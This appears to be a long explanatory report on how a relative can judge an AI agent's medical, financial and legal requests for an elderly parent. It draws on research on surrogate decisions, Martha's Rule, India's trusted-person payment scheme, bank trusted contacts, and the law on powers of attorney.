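Most of this evidence is about decisions that an agent will rarely send to Ana. More than 90% of the 151 scenarios in the review of 16 studies involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. One was about whether doctors should restart the patient's heart after months in a coma. People have little experience of such conditions, but Ana has spent forty years watching her mother choose doctors, complain about tablets and cancel appointments. She may well be right more than 68% of the time about everyday choices like these.

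The few findings on less extreme decisions are mixed. In one study in the review by Clayton and colleagues, surrogates predicted whether the patient would want residential care. They were right 79.5% of the time for patients without cognitive impairment but 62.5% of the time for patients with it. That is discouraging for Ana, whose mother has early memory loss.

However, Ruth can still tell Ana what she wants. The research measures how well relatives guess when they cannot ask, and Ana can usually ring her mother. She should do so before relying on memory, particularly when a request involves discomfort, privacy or leaving home. If Ruth's answer changes from one day to the next, Ana at least knows that the matter isn't settled.

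### What families notice in hospital

The evidence is more encouraging when relatives have to notice that something is wrong. Martha Mills, 13, injured her pancreas on a bicycle handlebar and died of sepsis in a London hospital in 2021. *Martha's Rule and the perioperative team* (Blackwood, 2026) recounts that her mother had repeatedly warned that Martha was getting worse, and that an inquest found she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier. England's National Health Service (NHS) responded with Martha's Rule, which lets patients, families and staff call for an urgent review by a separate clinical team at any hour. *Patient and family activated escalation systems* traces similar schemes in the United States and Australia to other potentially avoidable deaths.

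Hospitals received more than 19,000 calls under the English scheme, Martha's Rule, between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The NHS plans to extend the scheme to all emergency departments by March 2028.

NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of the first 13,481 calls. Families and carers made 9,682 of them, and 29% of these family calls concerned acute deterioration, compared with 60% of staff calls. Of the 9,145 calls from all sources that did not concern acute deterioration, hospitals still classed 3,340 as clinical concerns. These included 494 about medication problems or delays and 392 about delayed tests, although hospitals began counting those two categories only in June 2025.

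Callers also noticed patients whom the hospital's routine monitoring would have missed. Nurses combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature into an early warning score, and a high score triggers a review. In 1,816 of the 2,255 acute cases with a score recorded before the call (81%), the score was too low to trigger a review. Of those patients, 69% were then transferred or had their treatment changed. These figures include calls from staff and patients, but families made about two thirds of the calls about acute deterioration.

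Staff might have noticed some of those patients an hour later anyway, so the scheme did not necessarily save all of them from harm. NHS England warns against using the data to compare ways of detecting deterioration. Its statement *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) describes 524 transfers as "potentially life-saving". That is probably generous, because the monthly figures count referrals to a specialist in what appears to be the same category.

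Relying on relatives to raise concerns also has drawbacks. An outreach nurse writing anonymously in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026) recalls that an earlier local version of the service received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with genuine worries about a patient. The nurse says greater awareness has since brought more calls about complaints and waiting times. *National formative evaluation of the implementation of Martha's Rule* notes that patients and relatives do not always speak up, and that staff may ignore them when they do.

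### Why raising an alarm is easier than approving a proposal

A relative who calls for a review is comparing the patient with how they were yesterday, which requires familiarity with the patient rather than a diagnosis. Even very simple comparisons can be medically informative. *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* describes a scale that asks patients whether they feel better or worse than last time. In a sample of 103 patients, those who felt worse tended to rate their wellness in line with physical signs of decline, both a few hours later and the next day. These patients were judging themselves, but a relative at the bedside can make much the same comparison.

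A relative has to approve a medical action before it has caused any change they could notice. When the agent asks Ana about the naproxen, Ruth looks the same as she did yesterday. If Ruth took the tablets and developed large bruises, Ana would probably notice, and she would be right to call someone.

The consequences of a mistake differ too. When a relative raises a false alarm, a trained team checks the patient and leaves, so hospitals can accept a scheme in which seven out of ten family calls are not about acute deterioration. When Ana wrongly approves a request, the action may affect her mother without a trained person checking it first.

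The caller also chooses when to speak, whereas an approver must answer even when nothing seems wrong. The Martha's Rule figures count only the problems that people reported, so they cannot show what share of problems people notice. Families made 844 calls in March 2026, in a country with about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month. An approver is in the harder position of Li and colleagues' participants, who had to find the problem themselves and usually missed it.

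### Sorting an agent's medical requests

The table sorts five common actions based on this evidence. The sorting is inferred from studies of surrogates and hospital patients, not from a trial with AI agents.

| Action | Does Ruth want it? | Is it medically sound? | Is it genuine and permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking an appointment | Ana, after asking Ruth | Ana for routine visits; the clinic if symptoms are new or urgent | Ana, by calling the clinic |
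| Refilling a prescription | Ana | A pharmacist if Ruth's health or other medicines have changed | Ana, by checking the label and the pharmacy |
| Changing a dose | Ana can report Ruth's wishes and side effects | The prescriber | Ana, by calling the prescriber's office |
| Sharing records | Ruth first; Ana only if Ruth cannot answer | A clinician if leaving something out could affect care | Ana can check the recipient, but may lack authority to share |
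| Consenting to a procedure | Ruth first; Ana's prediction may be wrong | The clinician responsible for the procedure | The clinic must confirm who has authority to consent |

**Booking** is the medical action Ana can judge best. She knows that Ruth is confused before ten in the morning and refuses to see the doctor who talked over her. A bad appointment is also easy to undo. The exception is an urgent symptom, because an agent might offer a convenient slot in three weeks when Ruth needs attention today. Ana doesn't have to know what the symptom means to tell the clinic that it is new and ask how soon someone should see Ruth.

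**A refill** is often just as routine, and Ana can check that the name and strength match the last bottle. But she cannot tell whether the drug is still right for Ruth after a fall, a bleed or a new prescription from another doctor, so after any of those the request should go to a pharmacist. Refusing the refill when in doubt is also risky. If Ana blocks the apixaban and then forgets about it, Ruth could go without a drug that protects her from strokes, so Ana needs an answer before the old bottle runs out.

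**A dose change** needs the prescriber's approval, although Ana may know something the prescriber doesn't. Suppose Ruth takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. American prescribing instructions call for half the usual dose when a patient meets at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms (132 pounds) or less, and having a blood creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL, a sign of weaker kidneys. Ruth is 81, so she already meets one. If Ana has noticed that her mother's clothes have become loose, the dose may need to change. Ana can report the weight loss without knowing the rule, but to approve "reduce apixaban to 2.5 mg" she would need to know both the rule and the blood result.

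**Sharing records** is mainly a question of privacy, and relatives may be the people from whom Ruth most wants to keep something. She might be happy for the home-care agency to know about her blood thinner but not want anyone to read about a depression she had before Ana was born. If Ana doesn't know about the depression, she can't know to keep it private, and the approval request might reveal it to her. Ruth should decide what to share herself while she can. A clinician can advise on what the aide needs to know, and whether Ana may see or release the records at all depends on her legal position and the provider's access rules.

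**Consent to a procedure** calls for a conversation between Ruth, a clinician and, if Ruth wishes, Ana, rather than a yes-or-no request to Ana. Suppose the agent has found a date for a screening colonoscopy. Ruth may want the reassurance, but at 81 she may have less to gain from it than a younger patient, and someone has to decide whether she should stop her apixaban beforehand. Most relatives seem to want a clinician's help with such decisions. In *Families’ Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making*, a Japanese study of 60 people, 26 preferred to decide equally with the physician, and only one wanted to decide alone on their own knowledge.

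Ana should also correct the agent when it is wrong about what Ruth wants, even if it took its information accurately from an official record. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in medical records matched patients' stated end-of-life preferences only 30.2% of the time.

### Predicting what a patient would want

Software might help relatives guess patients' wishes more accurately. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very simple prediction rule based on surveys of Americans' general treatment preferences. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates given the same scenarios.

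A rule that used no information about the individual patient was therefore as accurate as people who knew that patient well. Both scores were probably higher than the usual 68% because the scenarios were easier. The rule could not identify people with unusual wishes, such as someone who would want life support even in a permanent coma. Shalowitz and colleagues expected that adding characteristics such as age and religion would improve it, but those would still describe people like Ruth rather than Ruth herself. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* argues for a version tailored to the individual. It opens with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagreed about what she would have wanted. A prediction might be most useful in cases like this, when relatives are confident but disagree.

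Howard and colleagues asked 26 experienced surrogates about using a predictor. If it improved accuracy, 21 would support its use. One said it would give her a starting point, and another thought it might make surrogates feel less alone in a role that can cause lasting distress. But 24 wanted the surrogate to decide how to use it. Five worried that hospitals might use it to deny patients expensive care, and one feared bias against minority groups.

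Some surrogates objected that they did not need the prediction tool because they already knew what the patient wanted. Howard and colleagues point out that surrogates who have known a patient for decades are often mistaken about the patient's wishes, so those most likely to decline the tool may include some who need it. Other surrogates said they would choose what was best for the patient, whatever the patient would have chosen. Better predictions will not resolve this objection, because it is about what a surrogate's job is. Earlier research found that most patients want decisions to follow their own preferences, even if this is harder on their families.

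Howard and colleagues suggest that clinicians could present the predicted choice as a default and follow it unless the surrogate objects. This would closely resemble an approval request and carry the same risk of anchoring. Ana could reduce that risk by writing down what she thinks Ruth would want before looking at the prediction. If the two differ, she has a good reason to ask Ruth again. Even with a perfect predictor, Ana would have an answer to only the first of her three questions.

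## Which financial and legal actions a relative can judge

The closest financial counterpart to the surrogate studies is a set of banking schemes in which a relative looks at someone else's payment before it goes out. These schemes weren't designed for AI agents, but the relative's job is much like Ana's.

### India's trusted person

The most ambitious scheme is in *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds*, a discussion paper that the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, published in April 2026. Indians reported 2.8 million digital payment frauds in 2025, worth about ₹229 billion, up from 260,000 worth ₹5.5 billion in 2021. In most of them, the fraudster deceives or frightens the account holder into sending the money. Banks call this authorised push payment fraud.

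Under the April proposal, the customer would name a trusted person, who would also have to authenticate any transfer of more than ₹50,000 (a little over $500) to someone's bank account. The rule would be mandatory for people aged 70 and over and people with disabilities, and optional for everyone else. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would be exempt.

A customer would have to wait 24 hours to change their trusted person or leave the scheme, and the bank would have to explain the risks of leaving first. Without these delays, a scammer could tell the victim to replace her daughter with an accomplice, or to switch the check off, during the same phone call.

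The Reserve Bank of India chose ₹50,000 because larger sums account for nearly 92% of the value of reported fraud. For a separate proposal, a one-hour delay on transfers, it suggested a threshold of ₹10,000. Frauds above that amount make up 98.5% of the value but only about 45% of the cases. Raising the threshold from ₹10,000 to ₹50,000 excludes less than seven percentage points of the value, and the trusted person doesn't have to review the payments in between. A cutoff by amount works well for fraud because a small number of large transfers cause most of the losses. It would work badly for Ruth's other requests, since the naproxen costs a few dollars and a legal waiver costs nothing.

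The 92% is the share of fraud that trusted persons would get a chance to stop, but they would still have to refuse. If they refused 60% of fraudulent transfers, about the rate at which Yan's lay participants refused unrequested actions, the scheme would prevent roughly 55% of the losses (0.92 × 0.60). If they refused 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured among its testers, it would prevent about 13%. Neither group consisted of relatives. Both estimates are also generous because they assume that fraudsters don't adapt, and a scammer who knows the rule can avoid it by asking for two payments of ₹45,000.

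The Reserve Bank of India listed two advantages. The trusted person is independent and unlikely to be under the same coercion or urgency as the account holder, and the check is particularly useful for accounts with large balances. One drawback it listed is that the trusted person might not be available, which would delay the payment. Another is that the scheme would give effective influence over payments to someone with no legal or beneficial interest in the money, while banks recognize only account holders and authorized signatories as people who may operate an account. The Reserve Bank did not list abuse by the trusted person, which is surprising for a scheme meant for vulnerable customers.

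### What changed in the November draft

The central bank published draft rules on November 23 and is taking comments until December 14. The rules would take effect on July 1, 2027, although a bank could adopt them sooner. IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026) quotes the trusted-person provisions at some length, and they are much more specific than the April version.

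The customer now sets the threshold. The bank then sends the trusted person the amount, the recipient's name, account number and mobile number, and any note the customer added when starting the transfer. The trusted person has one hour to consent. If they refuse or don't reply, the bank rejects the transfer. Both people must agree to the arrangement beforehand. The trusted person cannot access the account and is not liable for its transactions.

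The scheme is also voluntary for everyone. The April version was already open to all customers, although Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) describes the new version as extending the facility to them from people over 70. Even under the April version, a 75-year-old could opt out after a day. The real change is that older and disabled customers now have to opt in rather than opt out. That avoids treating every 70-year-old as incapable of managing a bank account, but it will probably leave out many of the people who most need the check, since someone who doesn't expect to fall for a scam has little reason to sign up.

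The November draft also excludes all payments through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment system, while the April version exempted only UPI payments to merchants. A scammer may therefore be able to avoid the trusted person by telling the victim to choose UPI in the same app. The central bank dropped the one-hour delay as well, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). The delay would have given victims time to reconsider even if they had no relative to ask.

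Families with agents must also decide how to treat a trusted person's silence. If silence means no, an inattentive trusted person cannot let a fraud through by ignoring the message. But every missed message becomes a refusal, so the wrongful refusal rate will be higher for a teacher than for someone who always has a phone at hand. This is usually acceptable for a large transfer to a new recipient, because the customer can try again that evening, but it would be a poor rule for Ruth's apixaban refill.

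The draft also gives the bank a reason to take a refusal seriously. The Business Standard editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) notes that a bank's failure to implement controls the customer has chosen would count as negligence. *RBI draft mandates 'Stop Switch' to curb payment fraud*, by MK, reports that this wider definition would apply from January 1, 2027, six months before the rest of the rules. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the trusted person has causal power because their refusal stops the transfer, and the bank may be held responsible if it doesn't.

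### Schemes in which the relative can only advise

The British bank Monzo gives relatives a much weaker role. It launched trusted contacts and two other security features in July 2024, according to Payment Expert's *Monzo reacts to UK fraud threat with trio of prevention features* (2024). Customers who turn on the added security set a daily allowance for transfers and for withdrawals from savings. To exceed it, they must pass one extra check: scanning a secret QR code, being in a known location such as their home, or getting a review from a trusted contact.

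According to Monzo's *A trio of industry-first security tools to help stop fraudsters*, the bank puts the payment on hold and shows the contact some of its details. The contact confirms that the customer is the one making the payment and that it looks safe. The customer then approves the payment with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, because "only you can actually approve a payment". A customer can have up to three contacts, who must use Monzo themselves. Monzo said on its forum that this requirement lets it be confident that the right person is doing the check.

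If a trusted contact thinks a payment is suspicious, the customer can cancel it or go ahead using a different security check, according to Monzo's *Trusted Contacts*. A customer who can't use any of their chosen checks can record a short selfie video instead.

This makes more sense as protection against thieves than against scammers. Monzo's explanation begins with stolen phones, and a thief can't easily produce the owner's face or the QR code in her desk drawer. A customer who believes the police have ordered her to move her savings can produce both. The contact's doubt may still make her reconsider, but a persuasive scammer will have warned her that her family won't understand. In exchange for this weaker protection against scams, Monzo avoids giving a nervous son a veto over his mother's spending. That is a good trade for a customer with sound judgment, but a worse one for somebody like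 Ruth, who may forget the contact's warning by the afternoon.

In Ireland, a relative can serve as a customer's Trusted Contact Person but doesn't review payments. A revised Consumer Protection Code took effect in March 2026, and the Central Bank of Ireland's *How the Consumer Protection Code Secures Your Interests* explains that customers can nominate this person for a firm to contact if needed. The nomination form from PTSB, an Irish bank, lists three reasons for making contact: the bank suspects financial abuse, can't reach the customer, or needs to confirm something important such as the customer's health. The contact can't make decisions or use the account. AIB's *What is a Trusted Contact Person?* sets similar limits, and Revolut's form adds that the contact is not a legal representative.

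The Reserve Bank of India notes that some American banks similarly let customers name someone for the bank to contact when it suspects fraud, and that this person can use the account only with a financial power of attorney. Since 2018, FINRA, which regulates American brokers, has required them to make a reasonable effort to get a trusted contact's name and has let them temporarily hold a payout from an older customer's account if they suspect exploitation.

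These contacts can't approve or reject anything. But unlike Ana's approval requests, a call from the bank is itself a warning, because the bank contacts them only when something already looks wrong.

There seem to be no outcome data for any of these schemes, including how many frauds a trusted relative stops or how many legitimate payments they delay. India's scheme is not yet in force, Ireland's is less than a year old, and Monzo does not appear to have published results since the launch. IFSC.ie's *With only 7 days before new consumer protection rules kick in* (2026) reports the closest evidence, a poll of about 150 Irish compliance professionals. They expected the trusted-contact rule to be the most valuable of the new requirements, but this was a prediction, and they were not relatives.

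### Why a relative may see a scam that the victim misses

The case for these schemes therefore rests on fairly strong reasoning about how scams work. In "digital arrest" scams, for example, callers pose as police or other officials, tell the victim that they are under investigation, and keep them on a video call until they pay. Business Standard reports more than 21,900 complaints in India between January and August 2026, involving over ₹6.47 billion. That is about ₹295,000 per complaint, almost six times the April threshold.

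The victim is frightened, has been told to keep the matter secret, and has no chance to think calmly. Her daughter, at work, receives a bank message about a transfer of ₹295,000 to a stranger. The daughter can see that this is odd without knowing anything about banking. She only has to call her mother to break the isolation that the fraud depends on.

A relative is even better placed to judge a request when the scammer impersonates a family member. The Reserve Bank of India notes that frauds on older and disabled people often involve a fake relative or an invented medical or legal emergency. If a caller with a cloned voice convinces Ruth that Ana is in jail and needs bail money, the request for approval goes to Ana, who is in a classroom and can tell that the story is false faster than any bank could.

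The details a relative sees may still mislead her. The customer writes the note attached to an Indian transfer, so a scammer can tell the victim to type "roof repair". The recipient's name may look ordinary but belong to the owner of a mule account, a bank account that fraudsters use to pass stolen money along. Ana might know that nobody is repairing Ruth's roof, but she can't see whether the receiving account opened last week and has already taken money from forty strangers. A bank may be able to see that, which is one reason to agree with Business Standard that customer controls can't replace monitoring by banks.

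An agent weakens this protection if it writes the request itself. In the Indian scheme, the bank supplies the amount and the recipient, and the scammer has not deceived the bank. If a forged invoice fools Ruth's agent, the agent may tell Ana that the payment is the final installment for the shower. Ana then starts from the same false story, as Li and colleagues' participants did, and only a call to the contractor would correct it.

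### When the mistake is the agent's own

A relative has an advantage over a scam victim because she is calm and isn't being deceived. This advantage doesn't help her when there is no scam and the agent has made a mistake about tax or chosen the wrong product.

Suppose Ruth pays for the shower from her savings and leaves her IRA alone. American law still makes her withdraw a minimum amount from the IRA each year, because the government wants to collect the tax it deferred. The amount is the balance at the end of the previous year divided by a number from an official table, which is 19.4 for someone aged 81:

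required withdrawal = balance last December 31 ÷ 19.4 = $194,000 ÷ 19.4 = $10,000

Markets have since fallen, and the account now holds $174,600. The agent uses today's balance by mistake and calculates a required withdrawal of $9,000. It asks Ana to approve a transfer of that amount from Ruth's IRA to Ruth's own checking account, labeled as this year's required withdrawal. If nobody notices the error, Ruth owes a penalty of up to $250, which is 25% of the $1,000 shortfall.

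There are none of the usual warning signs. The money goes to Ruth, nobody is in a hurry, and the arithmetic is correct for the number the agent used. To catch the error, Ana would have to know that the rule uses last year's balance. An agent in late 2026 is unlikely to get such a well-documented rule wrong, but if it did, Ana would probably miss the mistake.

She could still catch the mistake without learning any tax law. The firm that holds an IRA must tell the owner each January that a withdrawal is due, and must either give the amount or offer to calculate it. If Ana has that letter, she only has to compare $9,000 with $10,000. An approver can check many technical questions about money against a reliable number on a tax form or a bill. A layperson can compare the two numbers as well as an accountant can, but may not know that the second one exists.

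An unsuitable product is harder to catch because the relative may have no figure to check it against. Suppose the agent proposes moving $50,000 of Ruth's savings into a deferred annuity, an insurance contract that pays interest now and can provide an income later. The insurer is reputable, and Ruth likes that the rate is higher than the bank's. But the contract charges 7% on withdrawals in the first year and a little less each year after that. If Ruth needs all the money next spring to move into assisted living, withdrawing it will cost her $3,500.

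Ana knows that her mother has been getting worse since the summer and may need the money soon, which the agent may not know. An adviser would know that annuities have surrender charges. Somebody has to put the two facts together, and a yes-or-no request doesn't prompt either of them to do so. Ana can help by asking what it would cost Ruth to get all of her money back from any product next year. She doesn't need training to ask this or to understand the answer, but she does need the agent or the company to answer correctly.

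### Reading a contract is not the same as understanding it

Legal requests usually come with a document, which makes them look easy to check, but most people don't open it. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the license agreement. Most of those who opened it read only a small part.

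Reading a contract may not be enough for a relative to understand it. In *‘Whimsy Little Contracts’ with Unexpected Consequences*, Sovern, Greenberg and colleagues (2015) showed 668 American consumers a credit card contract that contained an arbitration clause, then asked what it meant. Fewer than 9% realized both that the clause was there and that it would keep them from suing in court. These were lay people reading for a study, and Ana would presumably take more care with a contract that affected her mother's rights. But many of the participants who noticed the clause still misunderstood its effect.

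How much a lay reader can check depends on the document, and the most common case is accepting a company's terms. Suppose the agent wants to order Ruth a medical alert pendant and accept the seller's terms. Ana can check the name, the monthly price, the length of the contract and whether Ruth would wear the pendant. She may overlook that the contract renews automatically for a year unless Ruth cancels in writing. She is even less likely to know that some American companies let new customers opt out of arbitration if they write within 30 or 60 days, and that her approval starts that period.

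Ana is better able to judge an appeal against a benefits refusal. Suppose Ruth has fallen, and the private insurer that runs her Medicare plan stops paying for a physical therapist's visits because it says she can now manage stairs alone. Ana was there on Saturday and knows Ruth can't. Appeals about care often depend on facts like this, and a daughter may be the best witness. She can also check the claim number, the dates of the visits and whether Ruth wants the therapist back.

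Ana is less able to judge the deadline. A patient generally has 65 days to appeal when a Medicare plan of this kind refuses to cover something. When the plan is ending home health visits that are already under way, the patient can also get a fast review by an outside organization, but only by requesting it by noon on the day before coverage stops. If an agent prepared a well-written ordinary appeal on day 20, after that deadline had passed, the approval request on Ana's phone would look like good news even though the chance of the faster review had gone.

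Failing to appeal is usually riskier than appealing. The health policy organization KFF, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), found that patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of Medicare Advantage plans' refusals to authorize care in advance, and that the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so appeals of the other refusals would probably succeed less often. Still, an appeal seldom leaves the patient worse off, so Ana can reasonably approve one she doesn't fully understand if the facts in it are true.

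Ana should, however, have a lawyer look at a settlement offer before she approves it. Suppose Ruth broke her wrist when she slipped on a floor that the home-care aide had left wet, and the agency's insurer offers $7,500. Ana can confirm the date of the fall and the amount, and she can ask whether Ruth wants the matter over with. She can't tell whether $7,500 is a fair amount for a broken wrist at 81. In exchange, Ruth would sign a release that probably covers every injury from the fall, including any that her doctors haven't found yet, and she usually can't undo it once she has signed. Medicare or her plan may also claim back what it paid to treat the wrist. If that was $4,000, Ruth would keep $3,500. Many American injury lawyers don't charge for a first conversation.

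A waiver can be trivial or very serious, and Ana can't tell which from its title. If Ruth wants to join an exercise class for older people, the studio will ask her to give up the right to sue if she gets hurt. American states differ on how far they enforce such waivers, and many refuse to when the business was grossly negligent, so Ana can't know exactly what her mother is giving up. She can judge whether the class is gentle and the instructor sensible, and those probably matter more. Refusing would also mean that Ruth misses the exercise. But if the home-care agency sends a "waiver" after the fall, Ruth would be giving up a claim she already has, possibly for nothing. Ana should treat that document as a settlement, whatever its heading. She can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the thing Ruth might complain about has already happened.

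### Asking an AI system to explain the law

Ana may well paste the settlement into a chatbot and ask what it means. With the models available in late 2026, this is much better than guessing. In seconds, a good model can point out that the settlement releases claims for unknown injuries, and it will explain the clause as many times as she likes.

A relative may not notice bad legal advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 288 lay people read legal advice written by lawyers or by a language model. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. They could tell the two apart slightly better than chance, so their preference did not come simply from mistaking the model for a lawyer. The experiments measured what people said they would do in imagined cases, and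 did not test whether they could spot wrong advice. The results do suggest that lay readers find a model's legal writing convincing, and they could be convinced even when the advice is bad.

If Ana asks Ruth's agent whether its own settlement request is sound, it may repeat the reasoning that produced the request, including any mistake. A separate chatbot given only the document and an open question, such as "what rights does my mother lose by signing this?", is less likely to repeat the error. It will still miss a deadline in a letter that Ana didn't paste in. The chatbot's answer is probably good enough for a pendant contract. For a settlement, the chatbot is more useful for preparing questions for a lawyer than for replacing one.

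### Sorting an agent's financial and legal requests

The table matches each of the three questions with the person best placed to answer it. The entries on scams are based on the reasoning behind the bank schemes, and the legal entries on studies of lay people in general, but nobody has tested these matches with relatives.

| Action | Does Ruth want it? | Is it financially or legally sound? | Is it genuine and permitted? |
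|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a regular bill | Ana | Ana, by comparing it with earlier bills | Ana, if the payee and account haven't changed |
| Sending money to someone new | Ana, after asking Ruth in private | Ana, if the price is easy to compare | Ana, by calling a number she already has; the bank for the receiving account |
| Withdrawing from a retirement account | Ana | A tax preparer; Ana can match the amount to the account firm's letter | The account firm must confirm who has authority |
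| Buying an annuity or investment | Ruth first; Ana can say when Ruth may need the money | An adviser who earns nothing from the sale | Ana can check that the seller is licensed |
| Accepting terms | Ana | Ana for price and length; a lawyer if health, housing or large sums are involved | Ana can check the company, but may lack authority to accept |
| Appealing a benefits refusal | Ana | Ana for the facts; a benefits adviser for deadlines and grounds | Ana, by calling the agency or insurer |
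| Agreeing to a settlement | Ruth first | A lawyer | A lawyer, who can also confirm who may sign |
| Signing a waiver | Ana, after asking Ruth | Ana for a low-risk activity; a lawyer if the harm has already happened | Ana can check who sent it, but may lack authority to sign |

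## Appointing the approver: authority, liability and misuse

Ana may be the best person to answer a request and still lack the legal authority to do so. When Ruth names her as approver, the company that runs the agent changes a setting in an app. A bank, a clinic or a home-care agency has no reason to treat that setting as permission for Ana to move Ruth's money, read her test results or sign a contract for her. If Ana taps yes on the care agreement and a dispute follows, the tap is evidence that Ana agreed, but whether the agreement binds Ruth depends on the authority that Ruth, a statute or a court had given Ana or the agent.

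### What gives a relative legal authority

The table lists the usual sources of authority. American rules vary by state, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own.

| What Ana needs to do | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Use Ruth's bank account or sign her contracts | Financial power of attorney | Lasting power of attorney for property and financial affairs |
| Make medical decisions when Ruth can't | Health-care proxy, a document naming a surrogate, or the state's rules on next of kin | Lasting power of attorney for health and welfare |
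| See Ruth's medical records | Ruth's written permission, or a health-care proxy once it takes effect | Ruth's permission, or the health and welfare power once Ruth can't decide |
| Manage Ruth's government benefits | Appointment as her representative payee | The financial power, or appointment as her "appointee" |
| Act when Ruth can't decide and has signed nothing | Guardianship or conservatorship, from a court | Deputyship, from the Court of Protection |

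In Britain, a relative who holds a power of attorney is called an "attorney", even without legal training. In American statutes, the term is "agent", but here that word is best kept for the AI system.

Ana needs both a financial and a medical document if Ruth's agent handles both kinds of work. Some institutions also ask for their own paperwork. The US Social Security Administration doesn't accept a power of attorney as authority to manage someone's benefits, and Medicare has a form for naming the person who will handle an appeal. For medical records, the simplest arrangement is for Ruth to ask the clinic to give Ana a separate login. If Ana borrows Ruth's password, the clinic can't tell which of them read a result or canceled an appointment.

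Ruth can sign a power of attorney only while she understands it, as people with early memory loss often still do. Once she no longer understands it, Ana would have to apply to a court to become her deputy. Age UK's *Arranging for someone to make decisions on your behalf* describes deputyship as granting similar powers, but a judge rather than Ruth would choose the deputy.

Families can also get the starting date wrong. Under the *Iowa Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a power of attorney takes effect immediately and continues after the person loses capacity, the ability to make the decision in question, unless the document provides otherwise. Some people prefer a "springing" power, which begins only at incapacity. *Financial powers of attorney*, an article for American lawyers, describes determining incapacity as a central difficulty in this area of law. With a springing power, Ana might be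 unable to pay for Ruth's care until someone had determined that Ruth lacked capacity.

### While Ruth can still decide

A power of attorney lets a second person make decisions without taking that right away from the person who signed it. According to ElderLawAnswers' *Is an Agent Under a Power of Attorney Entitled to Compensation?*, a trustee has total control over the trust's assets, while an attorney shares control with the person who signed. In England and Wales, the Office of the Public Guardian's *How to be a property and finances attorney* explains that an attorney can use a financial power while the person still has capacity, if the person wants that. An attorney can use a health and welfare power only after the person has lost capacity. If Ruth lived in England and understood what a colonoscopy involved, Ana's approval of the procedure would have no legal effect, whatever documents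 Ana held.

In English law, a person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. The Office of the Public Guardian, which registers powers of attorney and investigates complaints about them, illustrates this with a fictional mother, Enid, who has dementia. Her son Anthony goes shopping with her and notices that she checks her change correctly. When she has to decide about some company shares, she gets confused and stays confused after he explains the options again. Anthony can use his power of attorney for the shares, but Enid keeps control of everyday spending. He must also try to help her decide before concluding that she can't, and he may not treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity.

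An approval setting can easily ignore all this. Suppose the agent needs Ana's approval for any purchase over $200, and her mother, Ruth, wants a $300 armchair. Ruth understands the price, can afford it and likes the color. Ana thinks the chair is ugly and rejects the purchase. No power of attorney entitles her to overrule Ruth on this, but the agent won't buy the chair. The app has given Ana more authority over Ruth than she should have, and she still lacks the authority she needs with the bank.

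Ruth can make the arrangement fairer by agreeing to it in advance, as customers would under the Indian central bank's trusted-person scheme. She might reasonably want Ana to be able to block a large transfer to a stranger, because she knows a good scammer could fool her. She is less likely to want Ana to be able to stop her from buying an armchair.

### Whether an attorney can hand decisions to an AI agent

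Suppose Ana holds a financial power of attorney and wants the agent to do most of the work. In England and Wales, an attorney must generally act in person. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* allows attorneys to take expert advice and to hand over specific tasks that the person who appointed them would not have expected them to do themselves. Attorneys usually can't delegate decisions that rely on their discretion.

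Under these rules, Ana could probably let an agent pay the gas bill, since Ruth would hardly expect her daughter to type in the account number every month. Choosing an annuity requires discretion, so Ana would have to do that herself. If the agent proposes an annuity and Ana approves it without evaluating it, the agent has in effect made the decision. Ana may then have broken the rule against delegation while creating a record that makes it look as if she followed it.

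American law is more permissive in some ways. Many states have based their law on the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute reproduced with its official comments by the Alaska Bar Association. It lets an attorney delegate authority only if the document expressly grants that power. Delaware's version, as quoted by FindLaw, is narrower and refers to cases where all the successor attorneys have become unavailable. However, the Maine Legislature's *Agent's duties* says an attorney who engages "another person" isn't liable for that person's mistakes if she used care, competence and diligence in choosing and monitoring them. A court might count the company that runs the AI agent as such a person, but it would be harder to count the software.

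Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* makes a more developed case for delegation to AI, though it concerns trustees who invest a trust's money. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act lets trustees delegate investing if they choose the delegate carefully, define the job and review the work. It doesn't define who or what can be a delegate, and courts have focused on how well trustees carried out these three steps. Palkowski concludes that AI systems probably qualify as delegates, provided the trustee doesn't rely on them passively.

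The argument is plausible for trustees but weaker for Ana. Statute allows trustees to delegate, but an attorney may need an express grant of that power. The investment law also requires the delegate to exercise reasonable care, and it is hard to see how software could owe anyone that duty. Even without these problems, Ana would have to monitor an agent whose tax decisions she can't judge. No court appears to have decided whether an attorney may use an AI agent this way. Until one does, Ana's safest course is probably to use the agent for routine tasks and ask a lawyer to write that use into the power of attorney.

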